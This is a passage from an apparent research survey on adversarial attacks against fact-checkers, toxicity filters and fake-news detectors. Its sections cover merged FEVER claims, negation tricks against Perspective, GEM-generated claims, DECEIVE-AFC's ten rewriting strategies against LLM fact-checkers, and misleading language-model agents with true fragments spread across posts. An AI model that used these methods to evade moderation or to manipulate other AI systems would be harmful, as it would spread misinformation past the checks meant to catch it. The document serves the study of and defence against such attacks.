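One reason merged claims cause errors is that a system may find the evidence for one part of a claim and miss the evidence for the other. According to *DeSePtion*, an earlier system by Hidey and Diab retrieved all the evidence for 86% of FEVER claims that needed one sentence of evidence, 17% of those that needed two, and 3% of those that needed three or more.

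Those drops are much larger than they would be if the system had found each sentence independently 86% of the time. It would then have found both sentences for 74% of the two-sentence claims and all three for 64% of the three-sentence claims. The extra sentences must have been harder to find, probably because they often come from a page whose title doesn't appear in the claim. FEVER also gives systems little training in finding several pieces of evidence, since about 83% of the Supported and Refuted claims in its development set need only one.

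Another cause is that a single score can average over the parts. Suppose a classifier scores each part from 0 to 1 for how well the evidence supports it, averages the scores, and answers Supported if the average is above 0.5. A true part scores 0.95 and a false part 0.05.

| Text | Average score | Answer | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The false claim alone | 0.05 | Not Supported | 0.05 |
| With one true claim | 0.50 | Not Supported | 0.05 |
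| With two true claims | 0.65 | Supported | 0.05 |
| With three true claims | 0.73 | Supported | 0.05 |

The attack would fail against a classifier that used the lowest score instead of the average. Few classifiers explicitly average scores, but one that relies on shared words behaves much as if it did.

Small errors also add up. If a classifier judges each of four parts correctly 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, it judges all four correctly with probability

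0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66.

A merged claim with four true parts would therefore get the wrong label about 34% of the time. But merging a false claim with three true ones makes it less likely to be accepted. A classifier that judges each part as true or false and combines the results by the table answers Supported only if it accepts all four parts. This happens 0.9³ × 0.1, or about 7%, of the time, whereas the classifier would accept the false claim alone 10% of the time.

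So accumulated errors mostly harm true merged claims, and would help someone who wants a platform to flag an accurate post. Averaging helps people who spread false claims. (Checking the parts separately is one of the defences discussed later.)

### The second FEVER competition

*The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) describes a three-phase competition that tested several kinds of merged claim on the same set of systems.

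1. **Build.** Teams submitted fact-checking systems trained on FEVER. With the four leading systems from 2018 and the original FEVER baseline, this made eight systems.
2. **Break.** Other teams, or the same ones, submitted up to 1,000 new claims each, with equal numbers of all three labels. Before submitting, they could test samples of 50 claims on all eight systems twice a day.
3. **Fix.** The organizers released half of the attacking claims so that teams could repair their systems, and kept the other half for the final test.

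The competition used the stricter FEVER score, which requires the right label and, except for claims labelled Not Enough Information, a complete set of evidence sentences.

The organizers scored each set of attacks by its potency and each system by its resilience:

Potency(a) = cₐ × (1/|S|) × Σₛ (1 − f(s, a))

Resilience(s) = Σₐ cₐ f(s, a) / Σₐ cₐ

Here, a is a set of attacks, s is one of the |S| systems, and f(s, a) is that system's FEVER score on the set. The correct rate cₐ is the share of claims that passed the organizers' checks. For example, the systems failed on average on 68.51% of the claims from Hidey's team, and 81.44% of the claims were correct. The potency was therefore 0.6851 × 0.8144, or 55.79%.

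The correct rate matters because a perfect system would be scored as wrong on every mislabelled claim. *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems* argues for this kind of hand-checking, and the organizers checked all the submitted claims themselves.

| System | FEVER score on ordinary claims | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Papelo | 57.36% | 37.31% |
| UCL | 62.52% | 35.83% |
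| DOMLIN | 68.46% | 35.82% |
| CUNLP (Hidey's team) | 67.08% | 32.92% |
| UNC | 64.21% | 30.47% |
| Athene | 61.58% | 25.35% |
| GPLSI | 58.07% | 19.63% |
| Original baseline | 27.45% | 11.06% |

Papelo was the most resilient system but came only seventh on ordinary claims. Part of its lead may have come from often answering Not Enough Information. A third of the submitted claims were supposed to have that label, so a program that always gave it would have a resilience of about 33%, higher than five of the eight systems. Papelo gave that answer to most of the rule-based rewrites that Thorne and Vlachos tested.

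The resilience formula also does not account for the number of claims in each set. The winning attack team's few dozen test claims counted slightly more than the roughly 500 from Hidey's team because a larger share of the winning team's claims was correct.

| Attacks | Correct rate | Potency |
|---|---|---|
| TMLab (the GEM team) | 84.81% | 66.83% |
| CUNLP (Hidey's team) | 81.44% | 55.79% |
| NbAuzDrLqg | 64.71% | 51.54% |
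| Rule-based rewrites by the organizers | 82.33% | 49.68% |

Papelo's team submitted only Not Enough Information claims, which broke the rule on balanced labels. Its potency of 64.79% would otherwise have put it second. Although such claims require no evidence, the systems wrongly labelled about 71% of them as Supported or Refuted.

### Joining claims and adding steps

Hidey and colleagues wrote 1,000 attacking claims, almost half of them merged in one of three ways.

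A program generated claims by joining two FEVER claims about the same subject with a conjunction, as in "Janet Leigh was from New York and was an author". Her Wikipedia page mentions her writing but not New York, so the label is Not Enough Information.

A multi-hop claim adds a detail that a fact-checking system can check only on another Wikipedia page. One example starts from the claim that *The Nice Guys* is a 2016 action comedy and adds that its director is a Danish screenwriter known for *Lethal Weapon*. To check this, a system has to find the director's name, Shane Black, on the film's page and then look him up. Everything in the merged claim is true except "Danish". People wrote the multi-hop claims by hand.

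An unverifiable addition is a detail that Wikipedia neither supports nor refutes. For instance, adding "born in Seattle" to a claim that the musician Duff McKagan is an American citizen changes the label from Supported to Not Enough Information.

The next table shows the competition systems' average failure rate on these claims. A correct label without the required evidence counts as a failure, as in the potency formula.

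| Attack | Claims | Supported | Refuted | Not Enough Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 129 | None tested | 55% | 63% |
| Multi-hop | 287 | 88% | 93% | 50% |
| Unverifiable addition | 50 | None tested | None tested | 50% |

The multi-hop claims were the most effective attack, but systems failed much less often when the correct label was Not Enough Information. A system that finds no evidence and predicts that label gets full credit on those claims and no credit on the others. The difference suggests that retrieval was the main problem.

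None of the conjunctions was labeled Supported, so the results can't show whether systems would reject a true merged claim, the error that accumulated mistakes should produce most often.

Hidey's team also built a system to resist these attacks. It selects evidence sentences one at a time and predicts a label after each, whereas many systems process all their evidence before predicting a single label. For the claim that Michelle Obama's husband was born in Kenya, a sentence placing Barack Obama's birth in Hawaii isn't enough until another sentence identifies him as her husband, so the predictions should change from Not Enough Information to Refuted. The system averages the probabilities over several steps to choose the final label. The team trained it on the original FEVER claims, without the attacks.

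This was the only entry in the fixing phase. It raised the team's resilience from 32.92% to 36.61% and its score on ordinary claims from 67.08% to 68.80%.

### Mixing facts with a language model

The most potent attacks came from Niewiński, Pszona and Janicka (2019), in *Generative Enhanced Model (GEM) for adversarial attacks*. GEM extends GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that continues a given text, so that it also takes a list of target words to include in the next sentence.

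1. A program picks a random Wikipedia article and a second article linked from its first five sentences.
2. It selects between 20% and 60% of the words in the second article's second sentence as target words.
3. It gives GEM a mixture of sentences from both articles, without the sentence that supplied the target words or any sentence that links to the second article.
4. It adds the title of the first article, and GEM continues from there.
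5. The program discards the result if it is too short or too long, nearly repeats the first article's opening sentence, or contains a number or date that isn't in the first article.

In one example, the first article is about Remmina, a remote-desktop program for Linux and similar systems, and the second is about a Microsoft protocol that Remmina uses. GEM generated the claim that Remmina is a client for Windows and must run on a Linux system. Both halves of the claim resemble text a reader could find in Wikipedia, but the first half is wrong.

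Two linguists independently labelled each generated claim and agreed on only 58.5% of them. In the final count, 72.6% were Refuted, 13.7% were Not Enough Information, 4.3% were Supported and 9.4% contained language errors. This imbalance is unsurprising given the label table, because if a sentence combines four details and each has an even chance of being true, all four will be true only about 6% of the time.

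To balance the labels, the team wrote Supported claims by hand, using tricks such as double negation, comparisons and unusual paraphrases. The final entry had 104 generated claims and 51 handwritten ones. The eight systems failed on an average of 78.80% of the claims in the test half. After adjustment for incorrect claims, the potency was 66.83%.

Fact mixing doesn't seem to explain the win. In the organizers' breakdown of correct claims, the systems failed on about 62% of GEM's generated claims, well below the rate for the whole entry, so the other claims must have raised the average. The breakdown lists nine paraphrases from the team, and no system gave both the right label and the right evidence for any of them. Liu and colleagues attribute this zero score to fact mixing, but in the breakdown it belongs to the paraphrases. The systems also failed on about 62% of Hidey's conjunctions, so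 by this measure a language model that blended two articles was no more effective than a program that inserted "and". This report later discusses whether the generated claims are valid attacks.

### Failed retrieval and failed judgement

A system can mislabel a merged claim because it lacks the evidence or because it misjudges the evidence it has. The table gives a first indication of which happened in the competition, using the eight systems' averages on claims that the organizers accepted as correct.

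| Attack | Claims | Right label | Right label and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 50 | 42.5% | 38.3% |
| Multi-hop | 130 | 51.6% | 31.5% |
| GEM's generated claims | 44 | 40.6% | 38.1% |
| GEM team's paraphrases | 9 | 43.1% | 0% |

The gap between the last two columns is the share of claims that systems labelled correctly without finding the required evidence. For multi-hop claims it is 20 points, so many correct labels were guesses or came from cues in the claim. A small gap is harder to interpret, because a system that finds no evidence may also give the wrong label. Ratings also varied widely between systems, with a standard deviation of 18 points for the conjunctions in the last column.

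Hidey and colleagues provide the missing figure for two of their own systems, which is how often each retrieved the required evidence.

| Attack | System | Evidence found | Right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | Earlier | 92.0% | 17.0% |
| Conjunction | New | 92.0% | 40.7% |
| Multi-hop | Earlier | 29.1% | 55.8% |
| Multi-hop | New | 45.3% | 33.7% |
| Unverifiable addition | Earlier | Not applicable | 48.0% |
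| Unverifiable addition | New | Not applicable | 80.0% |

The systems often mislabelled conjunctions, even though they nearly always had the evidence that refuted them. The earlier system labelled only about one in six correctly. Predicting a label after each sentence more than doubled its accuracy without changing the evidence found. The percentages are consistent with a set of about 59 claims, so they are imprecise, but the team reports that the improvement is statistically significant.

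The earlier system made the same kind of error on the unverifiable claim that Taran Killam is a stage actor. It retrieved the correct evidence, which shows that he is an actor, but mislabeled the claim. One would expect this error from a system that averages over the parts or relies on shared words.

On multi-hop claims, the new system found the evidence more often than the earlier one but labelled fewer claims correctly, so retrieval errors were not the only problem. Hidey's team suspects that it learned a bias in the wording of claims or the frequency of labels. The earlier system's higher accuracy is also misleading, because that system had the required evidence for only about a third of the claims it labelled correctly.

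A better retriever would therefore help with multi-hop claims but help little with conjunctions. All these systems date from 2020 or earlier, and language models that search the web may fail at a different step.

### Whether a verdict on the whole follows from the parts

A classifier can be tested for consistency without knowing the correct labels. If it answers yes to "Peter Yates directed Bullitt" and no to "Peter Yates produced Bullitt", it should answer no to "Peter Yates directed and produced Bullitt". In general, with v for the classifier's verdict:

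v(A and B) = yes exactly when v(A) = yes and v(B) = yes

v(A or B) = yes exactly when v(A) = yes or v(B) = yes

In *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2024), Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues applied this test to language models including Llama 2, Gemma and GPT-4o. They took facts from knowledge graphs (databases that store facts as links between things) and combined them with "and", "or" and "not". The models were inconsistent, especially on the more complex combinations, but further training on such statements made them more consistent.

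Consistency doesn't ensure accuracy. A model that answers yes to everything passes both tests above and accepts every false claim. Accuracy on single claims doesn't ensure consistency either. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on A, on B and on "A and B", with independent errors. If A and B are both true, its three answers are consistent in only about 75% of cases. (All three are right in 73% of cases, or 0.9³, and in another 2% the model wrongly rejects both the whole and at least one part.) If only one of A and B is false, the figure is about 83%.

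Ordinary mistakes therefore produce a lot of inconsistency, even in a model that has no particular trouble with "and". A test shows such trouble only if it finds more inconsistency than the model's error rate on single claims would predict.

The yes-or-no format also treats refuted and undecided claims alike, so it can't detect a model that mistakes Not Enough Information for Refuted. With three labels, a tester could require consistency in every row of the label table except the last, where the labels of the parts don't determine the label of the whole. Ghosh and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may be more consistent.

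### True statements that suggest something false

A merged claim can be correctly labelled Supported and still mislead. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) give this example in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*: "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her." Most readers infer that the fight came first and helped cause the decision. If John had decided before the fight, the claim would still be logically true, because logical "and" requires only that both parts be true, regardless of order.

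These attacks target fact-checkers that translate claims into formal logic and accept any claim that follows from verified facts. Given only the fact that tariffs for France will rise by 10%, such a system would accept all of these claims.

| Claim the system accepts | What readers tend to infer |
|---|---|
| Tariffs for France or some other European countries will rise | Tariffs for other countries may rise |
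| If interest rates do not fall, tariffs for France will rise | If interest rates fall, they will not |
| It is possible that tariffs for France will rise | It is possible that they will not |

The single fact supports none of the inferences on the right. Under the label table, "or" is the riskiest connective here, because a writer can use it to attach any accusation to a true claim and the combined claim is still Supported.

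Chan and colleagues argue from research in linguistics and psychology and run no experiment. They consider the objection that people who spread falsehoods do not need such constructions, because a plain false claim is more persuasive. They reply that automated systems could learn to produce compound claims that pass a logic-based filter. That is plausible, but some of their examples are too odd to persuade anybody. One states the French tariff rise twice so that readers will think there were two rises.

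As a remedy, they suggest asking a language model which inferences readers would draw, checking each one, and scoring the claim by the share that the evidence supports. This score has the averaging problem described above. If nine inferences are harmless and the tenth is a serious falsehood, the claim still scores 90%.

*Lying with Truths* (2026) spreads true statements over several posts, so that no single post contains the misleading combination. One language model selects and frames true fragments about a real news event to favour a false version of it. A second model divides this material into posts, ordered to suggest a false chain of causes. Separate accounts publish the posts, and a victim model reads them and infers what happened. In the published examples, the victim models accepted the false version, and so did models that were supposed to check their conclusions. These examples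 don't give a success rate.

*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) studies the same procedure and separates whether each fragment is true, whether the fragments together support the conclusion, and whether the victim accepts it. It also includes true accounts as controls, to distinguish a model misled specifically by true fragments from one that accepts everything it reads.

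A fact-checker that labels one claim at a time correctly labels every fragment Supported. Joining the fragments with "and" doesn't help, because the combined claim is also Supported. The false account can be checked only once it is stated, for example in the victim model's conclusion.

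## Toxicity and other classifiers that judge a text without evidence

A toxicity filter receives a comment without any evidence and estimates how likely the comment is to offend. The label rules for fact-checking don't apply to this task, because negating a comment doesn't always change whether it is toxic. Negating "You are an idiot" removes the insult, but neither "The bus is late" nor "The bus is not late" is insulting.

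These classifiers learn from comments that people have rated, and score words in the context of the words around them. A logical edit changes the score correctly only if the model represents what the edited word applies to. In "No immigrant deserves to die", the word "no" turns a hateful sentence into a defence of immigrants. If a model treats "no" as one more mild word, "immigrant" and "deserves to die" will still raise the score.

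Ignoring a negation can cause two opposite errors.

| Comment | Correct label | Answer if the classifier ignores "not" |
|---|---|---|
| You are an idiot | Toxic | Toxic |
| You are not an idiot | Not toxic | Toxic (false alarm) |
| You deserve to live | Not toxic | Not toxic |
| You don't deserve to live | Toxic | Not toxic (escape) |

An abusive writer benefits only when the classifier misses an abusive comment. A false alarm gets a harmless comment removed, often one written by somebody defending the target of an insult.

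### Perspective and the added "not"

The best-known case concerns Perspective, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores comments for toxicity. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017), Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues took nine abusive phrases from the service's demonstration page and put "not" before the insults. The average score fell only from 85% to 76%. The score for "It's stupid and wrong" fell from 89% to 83%, and the largest drop was from 80% to 65%, for a phrase calling Trump voters morons.

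If the scores are read as probabilities, adding a single "not" divided the odds of "toxic" by between 1.7 and 2.2 in all eight phrases that received one. This suggests that the model treated "not" as an ordinary word that slightly lowers the score. Bringing a score of 84% below 50% would require dividing the odds by more than five. In the ninth phrase, Hosseini and colleagues added four negations and removed one, and the odds fell by a factor of only 1.4, so the effects don't simply add up.

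Hosseini and colleagues called these results false alarms and distinguished them from their actual attack, which misspelled the insults or put dots inside them. The attack cut the average score to 14% while leaving the abuse readable. Alexiou and Mertoguno (2026), in *Not-in-Perspective*, blur this distinction by calling the insertion of "not" a negation attack and grouping it with misspellings as a form of evasion. But adding "not" isn't evasion, because it withdraws the insult.

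Alexiou and Mertoguno also found that the weakness had persisted. Perspective scored the first of the nine phrases 0.952 without the negation and 0.8 with it. They last accessed their web references in April 2022, so the tests may be several years older than the publication. *HateBench* (2025) provides more recent evidence that Perspective relies on individual words. Perspective correctly classified 81.5% of the harmless texts written by GPT-3.5, but only 46.3% of those written by GPT-4. Profanity appeared in 17% of the harmless GPT-3.5 texts and 53% of the harmless GPT-4 texts.

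Jigsaw will close Perspective after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for new access after February, and it offers users no help moving to another tool. From 2027, nobody will be able to repeat these experiments on the original system.

### HateCheck: one test for each error

Nine phrases are a small sample, and they test only false alarms. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains 3,728 short texts in 29 categories, two of which test both kinds of error. One category contains hate expressed by negating something positive, such as a statement that a group's lives do not matter, which a classifier can miss. The other contains negated hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die", which a classifier can wrongly flag. For every text, at least four of five trained annotators agreed with the label.

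Röttger and colleagues tested two BERT models trained on tweets and two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja. They tested Perspective in December 2020, using its "identity attack" score with a threshold of 50%. The last column below combines the two groups, and the last row shows a program that calls everything hateful.

| Classifier | Negated positive (140 hateful texts) | Negated hate (133 harmless texts) | Both |
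|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on 24,783 tweets | 85.0% | 12.8% | 49.8% |
| BERT, trained on 99,996 tweets | 60.7% | 12.0% | 37.0% |
| Perspective | 96.4% | 3.8% | 51.3% |
| SiftNinja | 2.9% | 96.2% | 48.4% |
| Always "hateful" | 100% | 0% | 51.3% |

Perspective got 140 of the 273 texts right, as many as the program that calls everything hateful. None of the classifiers did better. SiftNinja scored 96.2% on negated hate because it called nearly everything harmless, and it recognised only 9% of the hateful texts in the whole set.

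The escape case therefore looks less serious than the false alarms, at least for Perspective, which missed only five of the 140 negated positives. But Perspective also labelled as hateful 46% of positive statements such as "I love" followed by the name of a group, so it probably flagged some of the negated positives just because they mention a group. Some of the negated phrases are also common slogans that a model could learn whole, so the low miss rate doesn't show that Perspective can interpret negation.

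Abuse seems more likely to escape detection when it contains no hateful words. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial moderation services in 2024 but did not test negation separately. Perspective missed 20.9% of the hateful texts in a collection of explicit online comments but 75.4% in ToxiGen, a partly machine-written set of implicit hate.

Röttger and colleagues found a related weakness with quotation. Perspective correctly labelled only 15.6% of texts that quote hate speech to condemn it. In these texts, the quotation marks and the surrounding sentence function as a negation, because they show that the writer rejects the hateful words instead of asserting them.

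Test sets like this one can't show why a model fails. Röttger and colleagues name gaps in the training data and limits of the architecture as possible causes. Their two BERT models share an architecture but differ by 24 points on negated positives, which suggests the training data is the cause. They expect extra training on negated hate to help.

### Later models on the same tests

Newer language models handle negation better. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) asked three open models to classify the HateCheck texts. The models received no training examples, but most of the instructions included a definition of hate speech. The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over the definitions.

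| Model | Negated positive | Negated hate | Condemnation that quotes hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 99.9% | 63% | 6% |
| Mistral-7B | 91% | 92% | 23% |
| Flan-T5-XL | 83% | 78% | 15% |

All three models did far better on negated hate than the BERT models and Perspective had in 2020. Mistral's result is the most convincing because it scored over 90% on both groups, which a model can't do by favouring one answer. Llama leaned towards answering "hateful", so it caught almost every negated positive but also wrongly flagged more than a third of the negated hate.

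The gain didn't extend to quotation, where all three models were wrong at least three times in four. If they had learned in general to distinguish asserting hateful words from rejecting them, they should have improved on quotation too. Llama and Mistral may also have been trained on HateCheck, because its texts are public and the developers don't clearly document their training data. Melis and colleagues could rule this out only for Flan-T5.

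An overall score would not reveal any of this. In *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Combat Online Hate* (2024), GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored between 80% and 90% on HateCheck as a whole. But negated hate makes up only 133 of its 3,728 texts, so a model could get all of them wrong and still score 96%.

### A wrapper that reverses the score

Alexiou and Mertoguno tried to repair Perspective with a wrapper, a program that changes the classifier's input and recalculates its output.

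1. It expands contractions, so that "weren't" becomes "were not".
2. It uses a grammatical tagger from Stanford to find the words that each "not" affects, and continues past commas and conjunctions such as "and".
3. It cuts the text into negated and other segments and asks Perspective for the toxicity of each.
4. If a negated segment scores t and t is above 0.5, it replaces t with 1 − t.
5. It averages the segment scores, weighted by their number of words.

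Their worked example is the first of Hosseini's phrases.

| Segment | Words | Perspective's score | Score used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change is happening and it is | 7 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| not changing | 2 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| in our favor. If you think differently you are | 9 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| not an idiot | 3 | 0.932 | 1 − 0.932 = 0.068 |

The threshold in step 4 is there for segments like "not changing". Without it, the wrapper would turn a harmless 0.034 into 0.966.

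The weighted average of the last column is

(7 × 0.068 + 2 × 0.034 + 9 × 0.12 + 3 × 0.068) / 21 = 1.828 / 21 ≈ 0.087.

Alexiou and Mertoguno report 0.107. Reversing "not changing" as well gives 0.176, so it doesn't explain the difference. They also try a plain sum of the scores and a weighted average without reversal, but neither matches.

| Formula | Recalculated | Printed with the example | Printed in the results for this phrase |
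|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average with reversal | 0.087 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| Sum with reversal | 0.290 | 0.198 | 0.29 |
| Weighted average without reversal | 0.210 | 0.333 | 0.198 |

The sum agrees with the later results, so the example probably attaches some numbers to the wrong formulas. Every version is well below 0.5, so the mismatches don't change the phrase's non-toxic label.

The last row matters more than the misprints. Even without any reversal, the average falls to 0.21 because the insult takes up only three of the 21 words. Alexiou and Mertoguno set this version aside for that reason, but the average they prefer dilutes the insult in the same way. Suppose that in "You are an idiot who is not coming to the meeting about the new bridge", the first six words score 0.95 and the other nine score 0.05. The weighted average is 0.41, so an unrelated "not" later in the sentence has kept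 the insult from being flagged, even though the sentence doesn't deny it.

Another version avoids counting words. It compares the score A′ of the sentence with the insult intact, the score B of the part that stays the same, and the score C′ of the insult alone. A factor ζ makes the parts agree with Perspective's score for the whole, and the wrapper then applies this factor to the negated sentence:

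ζ = A′ / (B + C′) and A = ζ × (B + 1 − C′)

With A′ = 0.952, C′ = 0.932 and B = 0.12 (the score printed for the third segment above), ζ is about 0.905 and the negated sentence scores 0.17. A variant that applies the factor only to the insult's score gives 0.18. Both results match the printed ones.

The second approach replaces negated words with their opposites. The program looks up as many as five antonyms for each negated word, inserts them in the sentence, has a paraphrasing tool reword the results, and averages Perspective's scores for all of them. A refined version first works out which sense of the word fits the sentence. Both versions are slow. A comment with three negated words and five antonyms for each produces 125 sentences, and with ten paraphrases per sentence and one query per second, scoring it would take about 21 minutes. The approach is also limited because many swear words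 have no antonym.

### What the wrapper's results measure

For a larger test, Alexiou and Mertoguno took comments from two test sets Jigsaw released for a toxicity competition. They identified offensive words using a profanity filter and each word's effect on Perspective's score, then put "not" in front of each. This produced 382 sentences from the public set and 418 from the private one. They counted an answer as correct if the final score was below 0.5. In this test, they left the paraphrasing out of the antonym methods.

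| Method | Public set | Private set |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective alone | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Sum with reversal | 58% | 59% |
| Weighted average with reversal | 82% | 87% |
| Factor applied to the insult | 72% | 76% |
| Factor applied to the whole | 84% | 86% |
| Antonyms | 42% | 40% |
| Antonyms chosen by sense | 37% | 40% |

The improvement over Perspective is large on these sets, since 0.3% is about one sentence in each. But every sentence in both sets has the planned label "non-toxic", so a program that never flags anything would score 100%. The test therefore doesn't measure how much real abuse the wrapper lets through.

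Many of the planned labels are doubtful too. One comment is an obscene command made up mostly of swear words, and putting "not" before each of them makes it ungrammatical, but most readers would still find it abusive. In another, the program negated "scumbags" and "rot", but Alexiou and Mertoguno acknowledge that many highly toxic words remained. When an edited sentence is still abusive, Perspective's high score is correct and the wrapper's low score is an error, yet the low score is listed in the table as a success. Without human ratings of the edited sentences, nobody can tell how often this happened.

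They also wrapped two neural networks of their own, but each classified only five of Hosseini's nine original phrases as toxic. We can therefore infer little about either network from a low score after negation.

### Whether "not" means 1 minus toxicity

If a statement is true with probability p, its negation is true with probability 1 − p. A toxicity score, however, estimates how readers will react to a particular text. "An idiot" and "not an idiot" are different texts, and no law of probability relates their scores.

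The formula therefore oddly rates denying a mild insult as more offensive than denying a severe one. A severe insult that scores 0.95 gets 0.05 when denied, while a mild one that scores 0.6 gets 0.4.

A more serious problem is that no negated segment can end up above 0.5, because the wrapper reverses any higher score and leaves the others alone. It therefore cannot recognise a negation that makes a sentence hateful. If "do not deserve to live" correctly scores 0.9 as a segment, the wrapper changes the score to 0.1. Perspective caught 96.4% of the negated positives in HateCheck, and the wrapper would probably undo much of that, reducing false alarms but missing more hateful text.

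A denial can also be insulting by implication. "He is not a complete idiot" suggests that he is partly one, because "not" applies to "complete" and not to "idiot". "They are not liberal idiots who are uneducated", one of Hosseini's test phrases, may mean that they are not idiots, not liberal or only not uneducated. Reversing the score of the whole segment gives the same result for all these readings.

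For an insult that the writer plainly denies, a score of 1 − t usually falls on the correct side of the threshold. Deleting the denied words before scoring would do the same, and Alexiou and Mertoguno cite a 2018 study that recommended it. A model that had learned how "not" affects different phrases would need neither rule, and Mistral's results on HateCheck suggest that a model can learn this.

### Fake-news detectors

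The problem is harder for detectors that label a news text real or fake without looking anything up. A reader can tell from the words alone that "not an idiot" is no insult, but needs outside evidence to know whether a minister resigned.

*Fake News Detection via NLP is Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed three edits that change what an article claims but keep its style: distorting facts such as a time or place, exchanging the subject and object of a sentence, and inventing or removing causal links. Exchanging the subject and object is an especially clean test because "The senator sued the newspaper" and "The newspaper sued the senator" contain the same words, so a classifier that only counts words must give them the same score.

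*An Adversarial Benchmark for Fake News Detection Models* (Flores and Hao, 2022) tested two BERT classifiers with three other edits. One was trained on LIAR, a collection of politicians' statements with truth ratings, and the other on a Kaggle dataset of articles from the 2016 US election. The table shows how often each edit changed the predicted label.

| Edit | Expected answer | LIAR model | Kaggle model |
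|---|---|---|---|
| Negating sentences | The opposite label | 15.5% | 0.3% |
| Replacing a politician in a true text with one from the other party | Fake | 20.0% | 4.0% |
| Removing words such as "totally" from a fake text | Fake, as before | 0.0% | 0.9% |

Flores and Hao conclude that the models are vulnerable to the first two edits and robust to the third. They caution, however, that the models kept their answer in the great majority of cases under every edit and passed only the test that required no change. A classifier that hardly reacts to small edits of any kind would produce the same results.

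The LIAR model's larger numbers don't show better understanding either. It classified only 57.5% of unedited statements correctly, not far above chance, so many of its label changes may be noise. The Kaggle model was right on 98.8% of ordinary articles, which makes its 0.3% more informative. It evidently separated the two kinds of article using features that had almost nothing to do with whether their sentences were negated. The outlets' style is a likely candidate, as in the news task of Przybyła and colleagues.

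Some of the expected labels may also be wrong. Flores and Hao assume that an ideal detector would give opposite labels to a text and its negation. This holds for a single claim that the negation covers completely. But their script changes only certain verbs, such as "is" and "should", in sentences with a singular subject, and they admit that it may not negate a sentence fully. If an article contains five false claims and the script reverses two of them, the article is still fake, so its label should not change.

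Removing an intensifying adverb can also change whether a claim is true. "The party completely opposes the bill" may be false while "The party opposes the bill" is true, because the second claim is weaker. A detector that switched from "fake" to "real" on such a pair would be right, but the benchmark would count the switch as an error.

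## Attacks on fact-checkers that use language models and web search

A fact-checker built on a language model with web search can look up whether a minister resigned, which a detector that reads only the article can't do. The model reads the claim, writes search queries, collects pages and reasons from them to a verdict, usually with a written explanation. Unlike the FEVER systems, it isn't limited to a fixed set of Wikipedia pages, and it can search again if the first results are poor.

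A logical edit can cause an error in the search query, the reading of the evidence, or the final inference. If "Reign Over Me was made in 2010" becomes "The drama in which Adam Sandler plays a grieving widower was made in 2010", the model has to identify the film before it can search for the date. If the claim also names the cast, most pages will confirm the cast, and the model may read that as support for the whole claim. A double negation leaves the search terms in place, so the model should find the right pages, but it may still infer the wrong verdict from them.

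Search is usually the weaker step, even on unaltered claims. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points when evidence chosen by annotators replaced the evidence that systems had retrieved. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (Chen, He and Li, 2026) cites accuracies of 54.2% to 72.8% with automatic search and over 81.6% with human-chosen evidence. We therefore expect edits that hide a claim's subject to do more damage than edits that only complicate its logic.

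### The ten strategies of DECEIVE-AFC

DECEIVE-AFC is the main attack designed for these systems. The table groups its ten rewriting strategies by the aims Ou and colleagues give them. The last column shows which ones change scope, negation or how claims are combined.

| Aim | Strategy | Logical edit? |
|---|---|---|
| Misdirect the search | Rare synonyms | No |
| Misdirect the search | Unusual names for people or things | No |
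| Misdirect the search | Redundant background information | Yes, merging |
| Misdirect the search | Key words spread over several clauses | No |
| Disrupt the reasoning | Irrelevant true statements | Yes, merging |
| Disrupt the reasoning | More complex syntax | No |
| Disrupt the reasoning | Conditional or speculative phrasing | Yes, hedging |
| Disrupt the reasoning | Double negation | Yes, negation |
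| Add steps to the check | Indirect descriptions in place of names | Borderline |
| Add steps to the check | Compound statements | Yes, merging |

Indirect descriptions are borderline cases because they can preserve a claim's truth value while making it depend on a second fact. For example, the widower version of the 2010 claim is false only if the film it describes is *Reign Over Me*.

The program rewrites each claim in a loop of at most ten rounds. GPT-4o writes a version that follows one of the strategies. A practice victim, GPT-4o with web search, then gives a verdict and an explanation. Other components check whether the verdict is wrong and whether the rewrite keeps the original claim's meaning. A planning component then ends the loop, requests another version or switches to a different strategy.

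### Results on four systems

Ou and colleagues used 1,642 claims from the test set of MOCHEG, a fact-checking dataset, leaving out claims labelled Not Enough Information. About half of the claims they used were true and half false. They tested the finished rewrites on three other systems that were not part of the loop. HiSS splits a claim into smaller claims and answers questions about each. LEMMA writes several search queries and adds the results to the model's reasoning. DEFAME chooses its search tools as it goes and decides how far to search.

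| System | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Fall in points | Largest fall from a spelling attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice victim | 90.5% | 57.4% | 33.1 | Not reported |
| DEFAME | 78.7% | 53.7% | 25.0 | 8.1 |
| HiSS | 77.5% | 61.9% | 15.6 | 8.4 |
| LEMMA | 66.1% | 51.1% | 15.0 | 10.9 |

The drop in accuracy that the paper leads with, from 78.7% to 53.7%, is for DEFAME alone, which lost the most of the three systems. DEFAME and LEMMA ended close to the 50% expected from guessing. The attack transferred only partly, since the three systems lost between 45% and 76% as much accuracy as the practice victim did.

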